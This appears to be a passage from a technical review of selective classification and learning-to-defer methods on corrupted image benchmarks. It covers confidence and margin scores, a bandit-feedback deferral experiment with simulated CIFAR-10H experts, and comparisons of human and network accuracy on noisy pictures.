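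Methods that bring in new information have a better chance of improving the order. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap the most. Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small extra network to predict a ResNet-18's mistakes from its internal values. On CIFAR-100 it predicted them better than the ResNet's own confidence did, but on CIFAR-10 it had almost no advantage. Both tests used clean pictures, and the internal values might be more useful for predicting mistakes on noisy ones.

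### Worse ranking or just more mistakes

Cattelan and Silva instead attribute the effect of shift to lower accuracy. They tested their classifiers on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, and six of them on ImageNet-C. The classifiers ranked their answers less well on both. But less accurate classifiers also rank their answers less well on clean pictures, and the results under shift followed the same pattern. A network whose accuracy had dropped under corruption ranked its answers about as well as a weaker network did on clean pictures.

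This seems to contradict Rabanser and Papernot, who treat shift as a separate source of error, but most of the disagreement comes from how they measure it. Suppose a classifier gives low confidence to 80 percent of its wrong answers and 20 percent of its right ones, and the system declines every low-confidence answer. The table shows what happens when noise lowers accuracy from 95 to 60 percent and those two shares stay the same.

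| | Clean pictures | Noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept | 76% of pictures | 48% of pictures |
| Wrong answers kept | 1% of pictures | 8% of pictures |
| Accuracy on the pictures kept | 98.7% | 85.7% |
| Oracle at the same coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Gap | 1.3 points | 14.3 points |

The gap grows elevenfold, although confidence separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before. We would therefore expect the gap to widen on CIFAR-10-C even if noise left that separation unchanged, so a wider gap doesn't by itself show that the classifier has become worse at detecting its mistakes.

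The evidence from Cattelan and Silva has limits too. Their normalized score got worse under shift, and although it correlates with accuracy, lower accuracy may not be the cause, since noise could damage both at once. Averages over 15 corruptions could also hide one, such as Gaussian noise, that harms ranking more than its effect on accuracy would predict. I still put more weight on their account for the typical corruption because its comparison is fairer.

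ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8 percent on clean ImageNet pictures to 58.9 percent at severity 2 of ImageNet-C and 26.5 percent at severity 5, averaged over the corruptions. At severity 2, an oracle choosing which pictures to decline could restore the original 80.8 percent accuracy while answering 58.9 / 80.8, or 73 percent, of them. A system using ordinary confidence could do so while answering 52 percent. Declining pictures at random would not have restored that accuracy at any coverage, so the confidence still carried a good deal of information about which answers the corruption had made wrong.

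Cattelan and Silva raised the 52 percent to 59 percent with a different confidence score. They subtract the average raw score from each of a picture's raw scores, divide the results by a measure of their overall size, and use the largest as the confidence. They set the method's one adjustable number using only clean pictures. The method noticeably improved ranking for 58 of the 84 networks on clean pictures, and the gains carried over to ImageNetV2.

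### Scores based on the margin

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, propose an even simpler score, the margin between the two highest raw scores. Multiplying all the raw scores by a positive constant can change the order of softmax confidences but not the order of the margins. They also prove that the softmax order approaches the margin order as the temperature falls towards zero, which helps explain why tuning the temperature and switching to the margin often repair the same networks.

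EVA, a network with 88.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet, was tested on a mixture of clean pictures and ImageNet-C pictures at severity 3. The table gives the percent error rate on accepted pictures, averaged over all coverages up to the stated limit.

| Pictures | Score | Up to 10% coverage | Up to 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Softmax confidence | 3.20 | 3.38 |
| Clean only | Margin | 0.16 | 2.39 |
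| Clean and corrupted | Softmax confidence | 4.52 | 5.93 |
| Clean and corrupted | Margin | 0.24 | 4.77 |

EVA's most confident answers included almost twenty times as many mistakes when ranked by softmax confidence as when ranked by the margin. The same happened on clean pictures, so corruption was not the cause. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from different places, softmax confidence did slightly better than the margin at low coverage. It also ranked VGG16's answers a little better than the margin did in Cattelan and Silva's tests.

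For CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues used a network trained to produce a separate abstention score. On a mix of clean images and CIFAR-10-C images at severity 3, the margin performed about as well as this learned score, and both outperformed softmax confidence. A designer can therefore use the margin to get much of the benefit of a learned score without retraining the network.

### Declining when the confidence itself is unreliable

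Fisch and colleagues changed the goal of abstention. Their system declines to classify a picture when its confidence is likely to be misleading, even if its answer is probably right. In their example, a patient has a 30 percent risk of lung cancer. The answer "no cancer" is probably correct, but a doctor needs an accurate estimate of the risk.

They leave the classifier unchanged and train a small second network, the selector, to give each picture a score $g$ between 0 and 1. The selector receives the classifier's probabilities and several measures of how unusual the picture is, such as its distance from the nearest training pictures. Let $r_i$ be the confidence on picture $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training minimizes

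$$\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(y_i-r_i)^2(y_j-r_j)^2\,g_i\,g_j\,k(r_i,r_j)\right)^{1/2} - \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_i \log g_i .$$

The function $k$ is large when two confidences are similar, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two terms. The first term penalizes the selector for accepting pictures with similar confidences whose outcomes are far from those confidences. The second term stops it from rejecting everything.

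This formula gives only an upper bound on the calibration error. An answer given at 0.5 confidence is always 0.5 away from its outcome, even when such answers are right exactly half the time, so the training also discourages the selector from accepting uncertain answers whose confidence is well calibrated.

Fisch and colleagues prepared the selector for unfamiliar corruptions by training it on pictures altered with AugMix operations, concentrating on the alterations that produced the worst calibration. They then tested it on the 15 main corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, with a classifier trained on clean pictures. For every corruption, calibration error on the accepted pictures was lower than with either accepting all pictures or accepting those with the most confident answers. The reduction was especially clear for Gaussian noise, where the initial error was large. Across their tasks, which also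 included ImageNet-C and lung scans, the reduction was 18 to 25 percent relative to simpler selection methods.

Such a selector would help a system that compares confidence with a fixed consultation cost, because the confidences it accepts are closer to true probabilities. It is less suited to finding mistakes. If a classifier is right half the time at 0.5 confidence, an ideal selector of this kind would accept those answers, even though they are the ones an expert could most usefully check.

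### Training for robustness and ranking together

The most recent method changes the classifier itself. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, combine adversarial training with a network that outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class. The probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e_k+1}{\sum_{j=1}^{10}(e_j+1)}.$$

With no evidence for any class, each of the ten gets a probability of 0.1. Nine units of evidence for "frog" and none for the others raise the probability of "frog" to 10/19, or 0.53, and ninety units raise it to 0.91. Training includes a search for the small change to each picture that most distorts the evidence, and the network learns to keep its evidence stable under that change. The system declines to classify pictures whose probabilities are widely spread across the classes.

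Sournac and colleagues measure abstention with the AUGRC, the share of all pictures that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every coverage. Lower is better. For a classifier with error rate $\epsilon$, it equals

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{\epsilon^2}{2} + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)(1-\text{AUROC}),$$

so both fewer mistakes and better ranking reduce it. The table gives results on CIFAR-10-C for networks trained with basic data augmentation. TRADES and IKL-AT are variants of adversarial training that penalize differences between a network's outputs on clean and altered pictures. The last column solves the formula for the AUROC, and is approximate because the other figures are averages over many conditions.

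| Training | Accuracy | AUGRC | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 76.1% | 5.58% | 0.85 |
| TRADES | 75.9% | 6.90% | 0.78 |
| IKL-AT | 76.7% | 6.40% | 0.79 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 79.9% | 4.58% | 0.84 |

The evidential method has the best accuracy and the best AUGRC of the four. Its AUGRC advantage over TRADES and IKL-AT comes from both making fewer mistakes and ranking its answers better, but its advantage over plain adversarial training seems to come entirely from making fewer mistakes. TRADES and plain adversarial training are almost equally accurate on corrupted pictures but differ clearly in how well they rank their answers, so accuracy can't be the only thing that determines ranking, even if it explains most of the change when the same network classifies harder pictures.

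With AutoAugment, a stronger form of data augmentation, the evidential method again had the lowest AUGRC, 4.32 percent, although its rival TRADES-EMFF was slightly more accurate, at 81.4 against 81.1 percent. All these networks were trained against changes of up to eight steps per colour value, the setting that Kireev and colleagues had found too strong for common corruptions. If no attacker is involved, a designer might therefore reduce the number of accepted mistakes further by starting from a network like Kireev and colleagues' most accurate one and then improving its confidence score.

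## Simulated-expert experiments: deferral on noisy CIFAR-10 images

A deferral system with several experts has to decide when to ask for help and which expert to ask. Dang and colleagues tested a system that makes both decisions on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 2. The system got 65.2 percent of them right, compared with 61.5 percent for a simple confidence rule. Their figures suggest that it chose fairly well among its experts but rarely used its own classifier's answer.

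### The human answers

The experts' answers come from CIFAR-10H. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes how online workers sorted all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each of 2,571 workers judged 200 images, 20 per class, by clicking one of ten labels around the image. The instructions asked for quick and accurate answers but set no time limit. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers excluded 14 workers who got fewer than 75 percent of these right. That left 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. Workers took 15 minutes on average and earned $1.50 each.

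Peterson and colleagues collected so many answers per image to study where people disagreed. If a third of people call a blurry cat a dog, the picture is ambiguous in a way that the single label "cat" doesn't show. They trained eight types of network on the full spread of answers, and average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5 to 84.5 percent. On ImageNet pictures of loosely related objects, such as zebras for "horse", it rose from 49.4 to 51.4 percent. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are so small that people make a measurable number of mistakes.

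Mozannar and Sontag found that their simulated annotator's accuracy, about 95 percent overall, ranged from 91.0 percent on cats to 97.8 percent on horses. Individual workers' accuracy also varies. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* reports nine workers who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

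All these people saw the undamaged images. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, only the machine had to cope with the noise.

### Three experts who each know four classes

Dang and colleagues divided the human answers into three groups, with about 17 answers per image in each. For each image, a simulated expert gives an answer drawn at random from its group. This alone would have produced three nearly identical experts, each right about 95 percent of the time, so Dang and colleagues also limited each expert to four classes and had it guess on the other six.

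| Expert | Classes it knows | Accuracy on all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | frog, horse, ship, truck | 44.5% |
| 2 | airplane, automobile, bird, truck | 44.3% |
| 3 | automobile, bird, cat, deer | 43.2% |

These averages are close to the 44 percent of the hypothetical expert in the theory section, who also knew four classes and guessed on six. The table implies that experts 1 and 2 are right on about 96 percent of the pictures in their own classes, and that expert 3, whose classes include cats, is right on about 93 percent.

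Automobiles, birds and trucks each have two experts who know them. No expert knows dogs, so only the classifier could do better than a guess on dog images. A system that chose experts at random would reach a knowledgeable one 40 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a system that chose perfectly.

### Learning from one answer at a time

The system works online, meaning that pictures arrive one by one and it learns as it goes. For each picture it computes 13 scores, one for each class label and one for each expert, and it usually takes the action with the highest score. With a small probability $\gamma$ it explores instead, picking one of the 13 actions at random. The probability of taking action $a$ is therefore

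$$q(a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ has the top score}] + \frac{\gamma}{13}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.13$, the top action has a probability of 0.88 and each of the others 0.01.

Afterwards the system learns only whether the action it took gave the right answer. If it wrongly answers "cat", it does not find out the correct class or what the experts would have said. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines called one-armed bandits, where a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays. Mozannar and Sontag's training data, by contrast, pair each picture with the correct class and the expert's answer. Bandit feedback is closer to what a hospital learns if it checks only the diagnoses it acted on.

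The difficulty is that the system hears little about actions it rarely takes. Dang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each adjustment by $q(a)$, so an expert whom the system asks in 1 percent of rounds causes adjustments 100 times as large. If an action has a probability $p$ of being right, its average adjustment is proportional to

$$q(a) \times p \times \frac{1}{q(a)} = p,$$

which no longer depends on how often the system tries it. The price is that single adjustments from rare actions are erratic. For an expert, the method also multiplies the adjustment by one minus the expert's cost, scaled as in the theory section. A right answer from an expert then counts for 0.95 and a wrong one for nothing, so wrong answers leave the scores unchanged.

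This kind of learning can leave the classifier undertrained. When expert 1 correctly answers "frog", the method raises only the score for asking expert 1, even though the answer reveals the class. The score for the label "frog" rises only when the system itself answers "frog" and is right. A system that starts without a trained classifier mostly picks wrong labels at first, while the experts are right 44 percent of the time, so asking is the better choice. From then on, the system tries the labels mainly through exploration.

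### What the guarantees cover

Dang and colleagues judge learning by regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule of the same type. They prove that expected regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

The proof covers only linear scores, which are weighted sums of the input values. It also assumes that a single linear rule can achieve as low a surrogate loss as choosing the best linear rule separately for each image. Dang and colleagues used a WideResNet, a large neural network, instead of a linear rule for the noisy images, so the proof does not cover that experiment.

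Dang and colleagues also prove a faster rate, $\sqrt{T}$, under an extra condition. Each class gets a value equal to its probability, each expert gets one minus its expected cost, and all 13 values are divided by their total. The largest share must then be at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 99 percent for 10,000 rounds. No expert can hold more than half of the total, because the class probabilities add up to 1 and no expert's value can exceed 1. The condition can therefore hold only when one class is almost certain and the experts are almost always wrong, which would make consulting them pointless. Even three experts who guess would violate it, because together they add about 0.29 to the total. Dang and colleagues call the condition a theoretical regime and do not claim that their experiments satisfy it.

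### The results

The baseline confidence rule uses the classifier's prediction when its confidence is at least 0.5, and otherwise consults one of the three experts at random. All figures are averages over five runs.

| | Learned system: share of pictures sent | Accuracy on them | Confidence rule: share of pictures sent | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 32.3% | 72.5% | 18.4% | 42.3% |
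| Expert 2 | 22.7% | 79.7% | 18.5% | 34.5% |
| Expert 3 | 39.8% | 57.6% | 18.5% | 42.9% |

The learned system had a mean deferral loss of 0.395, compared with 0.413 for the confidence rule. Dang and colleagues conclude that it achieves a better trade-off between accuracy and consultation cost and does not defer "in a naive manner". They add that it seems able to tell which pictures the classifier should handle and which ones an expert's advice is more useful for.

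The experts' accuracies support the claim about choosing which expert to ask. Each expert was right much more often on the pictures the learned system sent them than on pictures in general. Allowing for lucky guesses, about 68 percent of the deferred pictures went to an expert who knew the class, compared with 40 percent for random choice and 90 percent for perfect choice.

Under the confidence rule, expert 2 was right on only 34.5 percent of the pictures it received, well below its usual 44.3 percent. The rule picks experts at random, so the drop must come from which pictures are passed on. The pictures the classifier is unsure about apparently include relatively few airplanes, automobiles, birds and trucks.

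### Where the right answers came from

The table also shows that the learned system deferred on 94.8 percent of the pictures and the confidence rule on 55.4 percent. Dang and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy on the pictures it kept, but it can be calculated from the other figures. In the learned system, expert 1 answered 32.3 percent of all pictures and got 72.5 percent of those right, so it correctly answered 23.4 percent of all pictures. The three experts together correctly answered 64.4 percent. The system's overall accuracy was 65.2 percent, so the classifier must have correctly answered the remaining 0.8 percent. In the next table, only the first two rows are published figures, and the others are calculated in this way.

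| | Learned system | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Deferral loss | 0.395 | 0.413 |
| Pictures handed to an expert | 94.8% | 55.4% |
| Right answers from experts, as a share of all pictures | 64.4% | 22.1% |
| Right answers from the classifier, as a share of all pictures | 0.7% | 39.3% |
| Experts' accuracy when asked | 68% | 40% |
| Classifier's accuracy on the pictures it kept | 14% | 88% |

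The 14 percent is rough because it rests on a small difference between averages over five runs, but this hardly affects the conclusion. The classifier classified only 5.2 percent of the pictures itself, so even if it had been right on all of them, the experts would have supplied at least 60 of the 65 points.

An accuracy of 14 percent is close to the 10 percent expected from random guessing, and the system may have labeled many of the kept pictures at random. Ten of the 13 actions are class labels, so most exploratory actions are guesses at a label. In their other experiments, Dang and colleagues explored with probability $10/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, capped at one half. Over 100,000 rounds, the length of their news-article experiment, the system would guess a label at random in about 4.7 percent of rounds. If the image experiment ran similarly, the network almost never selected a label except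 when exploring.

The published losses, 0.395 for the learned system and 0.413 for the confidence rule, equal error plus 0.05 per consultation (0.348 + 0.05 × 0.948 and 0.386 + 0.05 × 0.554). Dang and colleagues state that they divide expert costs by 1.05, but that would give about 0.379 and 0.396, so the published losses seem to use the undivided cost. The learned system has the lower loss either way.

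### Knowing whom to ask without knowing when

If the learned system had deferred the same 94.8 percent of pictures but picked experts at random, the experts would have been right about 44 percent of the time. The system's accuracy would have been about 42 percent, 19 points below the confidence rule. Choosing among the experts added about 23 points, which put the system 4 points above the rule. Its gain over the rule therefore came entirely from its choice of expert, because its choice of which pictures to defer lowered accuracy.

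The confidence rule kept 44.6 percent of the pictures, and its classifier was right on 88 percent of them. Under the deferral rule from the theory section, with a consultation cost of 0.05, an expert would have to be right on more than 93 percent of those pictures to be worth asking. Experts 1 and 2 just exceed that threshold on their own classes, and expert 3 roughly equals it, but only if the system never sends them a picture from another class. A good rule would therefore also have left most of these pictures to the classifier.

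The strengths of the two systems would be easy to combine. A third system could keep the same 44.6 percent of pictures and choose its experts for the rest with some care. It would match the learned system's accuracy if those experts were right 47 percent of the time. Randomly chosen experts are already right on 40 percent of these pictures, and the learned system achieved 68 percent on the ones it deferred. The third system may not reach 68 percent, because low-confidence pictures are harder to send to the right expert, but 47 percent looks like a modest target.

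This argument is uncertain because the classifier inside the learned system may have been worse than the one in the confidence rule, for instance because it learned less from bandit feedback. In that case, deferring on almost every image could have been sensible. The experiment would then show that the system can find good advisers when it cannot classify well itself, but not that it can detect which images it is likely to misclassify.

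The confidence rule is also a weak baseline. It asks whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.5, although a randomly chosen expert is right on only 40 percent of those pictures. After the consultation cost, asking is worthwhile only when the classifier's chance of being right is below 35 percent. The rule also ignores which classes the classifier considers likely. If the top two are "cat" and "deer", expert 3 is the obvious one to ask. A baseline that looked up the best expert for the classifier's top two guesses would have been a much better test of what the learned system adds.

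### The comparisons that are missing

The most needed comparison is with the classifier on its own, but the published figures give only part of it. Under the confidence rule, the classifier correctly answered 39.3 percent of all pictures and deferred on 55.4 percent. If it would have been right on more than 38 percent of the deferred pictures, never deferring would have produced a lower loss than the learned system. That accuracy is quite possible for answers with a confidence just under 0.5, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether the classifier would have reached it.

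Sun and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-26, a small network, on the same noise at the same severity, and it misclassified 31.7 percent of the images. Its loss without any consultation would be 0.317, clearly lower than the learned system's 0.395. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Sun and colleagues trained the network with the correct labels, which bandit feedback does not provide. Still, a designer who could train such a network would have no reason to prefer the learned system with these three experts.

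Dang and colleagues also did not publish a run on clean images. Without one, readers cannot tell how much the noise changed the system's behaviour, or whether it would have deferred on 95 percent of clean images too. A system that defers appropriately should defer on far fewer of them.

Testing other severities would also help. Noise makes it harder for the system both to classify the image and to predict which expert would classify it correctly. As the noise gets stronger, the classifier's accuracy falls towards 10 percent, while a randomly chosen expert's stays at 44 percent. At some severity, even a system that had learned nothing about its experts would become more accurate by consulting one. A gain at a single severity is therefore weak evidence that the system has learned about its experts, but a series of severities would show whether it starts to defer more often at about the point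 where deferring begins to improve accuracy.

### Clean pictures and weaker classifiers

Most deferral experiments on CIFAR-10 use clean pictures and make the experts useful in some other way. Mozannar and Sontag paired the weakened classifier described earlier with simulated experts who classified the first $k$ of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. Averaged over the values of $k$, their system was 1.0 percentage point more accurate than a method that compares separate estimates of the classifier's and the expert's confidence, and 1.9 points more accurate than a rule trained to recognize the expert's classes and always defer on them. In theory that rule is ideal, because the expert is never wrong on those classes, but with limited training data it makes errors in identifying which pictures belong to them.

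The gain was larger with less training data. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, the paper's system got 70.1 percent right, compared with 62.3 percent for the method with separate estimates.

Mao and colleagues used other neural networks as the experts. When consulting them carried no penalty, the system reached 73.3 percent accuracy with one expert, 77.1 with two and 78.7 with three. When each consultation carried a penalty, which was higher for larger networks, the figures were 73.7, 76.3 and 76.4 percent, so the third expert added almost nothing. These accuracies are all far below the 95 percent that ordinary networks reach on CIFAR-10. A matching set-up in Mao's thesis, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), suggests an explanation, since its experts were networks of 10, 16 and 28 layers and training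 ran for 50 epochs without data augmentation.

The thesis also tests the choice between specialists. The system sent only 3.6 percent of airplane, automobile and bird pictures to an expert who guesses on that group, and only 3.3 percent of cat, deer and dog pictures to an expert who guesses on that one. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, about a third of the deferred pictures went to an expert who did not know the class. Noise, bandit feedback and the dogs are all possible reasons for the higher share, and a run on clean pictures would have helped to separate their effects.

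*One-Stage Top-$k$ Learning-to-Defer* (2025) uses six experts, each of which specializes in five classes of clean CIFAR-10 and labels images from those classes correctly 94 percent of the time. As with Mozannar and Sontag's experts, this specialization can make consulting them useful.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* instead uses an expert whose accuracy changes over time. Its system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers less when the expert seems to be tiring. During the test, as with Dang and colleagues, the system finds out whether the expert was right only for the pictures it defers. If it stops deferring, it has to rely on the last result it saw and may not notice that the expert has recovered. During training, however, it gets this feedback for every picture, which avoids the neglect that bandit feedback can cause. The system was consistently more accurate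 than a standard deferral system that ignores time.

### Why the classifier's own score matters

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, by four of Dang's co-authors, includes the comparison that the noisy-image experiment lacks. One of its tests used clean CIFAR-10 images, a small network and a pool of largely redundant simulated experts. The table gives the accuracy of each complete system.

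| Method | 8 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| Separate outputs for classes and experts | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| One-versus-all | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| Shared softmax | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| Linear loss | 70.3% | 70.3% |

Five of the six deferral methods did worse than never deferring. The shared softmax, which extends Mozannar and Sontag's loss to several experts, lost almost 20 points with 32 experts. One-versus-all would have looked like a strong runner-up if it had been compared only with other deferral methods, even though it did worse than never deferring.

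The system trained with the linear loss resembles the learned system of Dang and colleagues. Its classifier was right on only about 10 percent of images, no better than guessing, so the system's 70.3 percent accuracy must have come almost entirely from the experts. Complete dependence on experts can therefore arise even on clean images.

A second test used real human answers from CIFAR-10H. The classifier alone scored 89 percent and the best deferral system scored 96.2 percent. A single human answer is right about 95 percent of the time, so always asking a person would gain about 6 of those 7 points. The linear loss reached about 95 percent in this way, with a classifier that was right on fewer than one picture in ten. When the expert is more accurate overall than the classifier, the score from always asking belongs next to the classifier's own. This comparison would matter less in the experiment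 by Dang and colleagues, where always asking the same expert gives only about 44 percent.

### Deferral rules that first meet noise in the test

Dang and colleagues plot their results as learning curves, so their system apparently kept learning as the noisy pictures arrived. The task is harder for a rule that is trained on clean pictures and then applied to noisy ones. Wundram and Baumgartner tested such rules on photographs of the eye, with the mixed results described in the theory section. They trained ten versions of each learned system with different deferral costs, to cover the range from deferring nothing to deferring everything. Small changes in the cost caused large changes in the share of photographs deferred. Corruption made this worse, and lowering the cost sometimes led one of the systems to defer less.

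A hospital with a fixed number of specialists would struggle to plan around such a system. Wundram and Baumgartner judged each system by its accuracy on the photographs it kept, so the experiment had no expert, simulated or human. It therefore tested only when to ask, not whom to ask. Together with the noisy CIFAR-10 experiment, it suggests that noise disrupts the decision to ask more than the choice of whom to ask, though the tasks and methods differ too much for a firm conclusion.

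### "Corrupted" can mean wrong labels

Some deferral studies that report results on "corrupted" data leave every image intact. Soen and colleagues use a "corrupted" CIFAR-100 in which the corruption is in the training data. In one version, they randomly changed the labels of images in the first 10 of the 100 classes. In another, they kept 500 training images for each of the first 25 classes and 50 for each of the rest. In a third, the expert saw a fifth of the training images outside its specialty. The test images and their labels were clean in all three versions.

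Such changes create classes on which the classifier or the expert is weak. Soen and colleagues then train the deferral rule on separate, clean data, where those weaknesses are visible, and test it on data of the same kind. On data without such changes, all the methods performed similarly. On the changed data, the new method was usually the best or second best, and it was consistently better than deferring when the classifier's confidence is low. This shows that a rule can learn where an expert helps, but not how the rule would cope with damage that first appears in the test.

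Dang and colleagues also use wrong labels in an experiment with artificial data. At least initially, they mislabeled about 30 percent of the cases in four of the six classes, and two of the three experts each knew the changed labels for two of those classes. The classifier could not predict which labels had changed, so it had good reason to ask about those four classes. The labels in the other two classes began without errors, and the best policy there was for the system to answer by itself. The system learned to ask the two knowledgeable experts often and the third, who only guessed, rarely. As in the noisy-image experiment, it succeeded most clearly in choosing whom to ask. However, an expert who knows the changed labels has information that no image contains, whereas a person looking at a noisy photograph sees the same noisy image as the classifier.

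## Experiments in which the consulted party sees the noisy image too

Noise could not affect the simulated experts of Dang and colleagues, but a radiologist usually looks at the same grainy scan as the program. When researchers gave people and neural networks the same noisy pictures in 2017 and 2018, people lost far less accuracy, so consulting an ordinary person would have helped. The best networks have since matched people on most kinds of image corruption. But people and networks still tend to make mistakes on different pictures, so a person could correct some of a network's errors.

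### People against networks on noisy pictures

In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 online workers to tell ten dog breeds apart, with example pictures of each breed available throughout the test. The test pictures had either blur or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 to 200 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The mildest noise, equal to σ = 0.16 on a 0–1 scale, was stronger than any Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, but the pictures were much larger than CIFAR-10-C's.

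The workers classified 92.9 percent of clean images correctly, about the same as the three networks. On corrupted images they did much better than the networks, including those trained on the same kind of corruption.

The procedure probably overstated the workers' accuracy a little. Each picture first appeared with the strongest noise and was shown again with milder noise only if the answer was wrong. A right answer also counted as right at every milder level. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would therefore score 41 percent at the mildest level, which is the chance of being right at least once in five tries. A network that gives the same answer every time would score only 10 percent, and strong noise did push the ordinary networks towards one or two labels.

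A second experiment gave people less time. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, showed eight people each picture for 100 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement. The classes were easy, such as elephants and butterflies. Networks trained on damaged pictures were nearly as accurate as the people at most noise levels, but the people still did better at the strongest.

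*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) measured how quickly accuracy falls. Five people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then saw a patterned mask, and then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of 16 classes. The noise changed every pixel by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, with all amounts equally likely.

| | No noise | Noise of up to ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
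| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

This noise has a standard deviation of 0.058, almost the same as that of Gaussian noise at severity 2 in CIFAR-10-C. But the pictures were greyscale and had only 30 percent of their original contrast, so the noise was more than three times as strong relative to the picture.

With a penalty of 0.05 per consultation, VGG-16 should not consult an average person about the noise-free images, because the person is right less often than the network. With noise of ±0.1, consulting the person about every image would cut the expected loss from 0.56 to 0.30. This noise lowers the network's accuracy about nine times as much as the person's.

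The advantage shrinks again when the noise is very strong. People got about 46 percent right at ±0.35 and 17 percent at ±0.6, where guessing gives 6 percent. At ±0.6, the average person therefore beats guessing by only about 11 points, and the consultation cost is almost half of that. The networks failed at much lower noise levels than people did. At ±0.35, AlexNet labelled 92 percent of the pictures "bottle".

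Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, extended the comparison to twelve kinds of damage and 82,880 human answers. People were much more accurate than networks on noise and blur, but only slightly more accurate on low contrast and phase noise. The researchers then trained networks on damaged pictures. Each network beat people by a large margin on the damage it had trained on, but one trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise. Networks trained on every kind of damage except one of these two noises scored 11 to 14 percent on the omitted noise, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70 percent.

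Dodge and Karam had found that people outperformed even networks trained on the kind of distortion they were tested on. Their result probably differs from that of Geirhos and colleagues because of the amount of training and the viewing time. Dodge and Karam adapted their dog-breed networks with 250 pictures, whereas Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet's 1.3 million. The workers in the dog-breed study could also look at each picture for as long as they liked, and typically took about six seconds on a clean one.

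### Newer networks have caught up

By 2021 the best networks matched or beat people on most kinds of damage, even without training on each one. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Networks overtook people on 12 of the sets, including uniform noise. Most of the improvement came from larger training sets of 14 million to 940 million pictures.

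Such training sets contain many noisy and blurred photographs, so part of the improvement may reflect familiarity with this kind of damage. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six kinds of damage that hardly occur on the web, such as replacing the picture with a mosaic of other small pictures. They tested 58 networks and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best network roughly matched the best person on three kinds of damage and was far better on the other three. People still beat every network on the strongest version of one kind, which cuts the picture into bent vertical strips.

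Some of the networks' remaining mistakes were avoidable. One large network's accuracy on the mosaics rose from 45 to 81 percent after it trained on damage of this kind, so the pictures still contained useful information that the network had missed. An expert looking at the same damaged picture could in principle supply that information. But the average person is no longer more accurate than the best networks, so consulting one helps only if that person correctly classifies pictures that the network gets wrong.

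### Whether both miss the same pictures

The table assumes that a classifier and an expert are each right on 70 percent of pictures. The first figure in each cell applies if their errors are independent, and the second if they get exactly the same pictures wrong.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 49% / 70% | 21% / 0% |
| Classifier wrong | 21% / 0% | 9% / 30% |

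Consulting can only help on the pictures in the lower left cell. At best, the system hands over exactly those, so the gain $G$ from the theory section has a tighter ceiling:

$$G \le (1-c) \times P(\text{classifier wrong and expert right}).$$

With a penalty of 0.05 per consultation, the ceiling is 0.20 if the errors are independent and 0 if they are identical. The earlier ceiling, which assumed a perfect expert, is 0.285 in both cases.

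Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure the overlap with a number they call error consistency. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of pictures on which both parties are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, independent errors would make this share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

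is the error consistency. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both fail on the same pictures.

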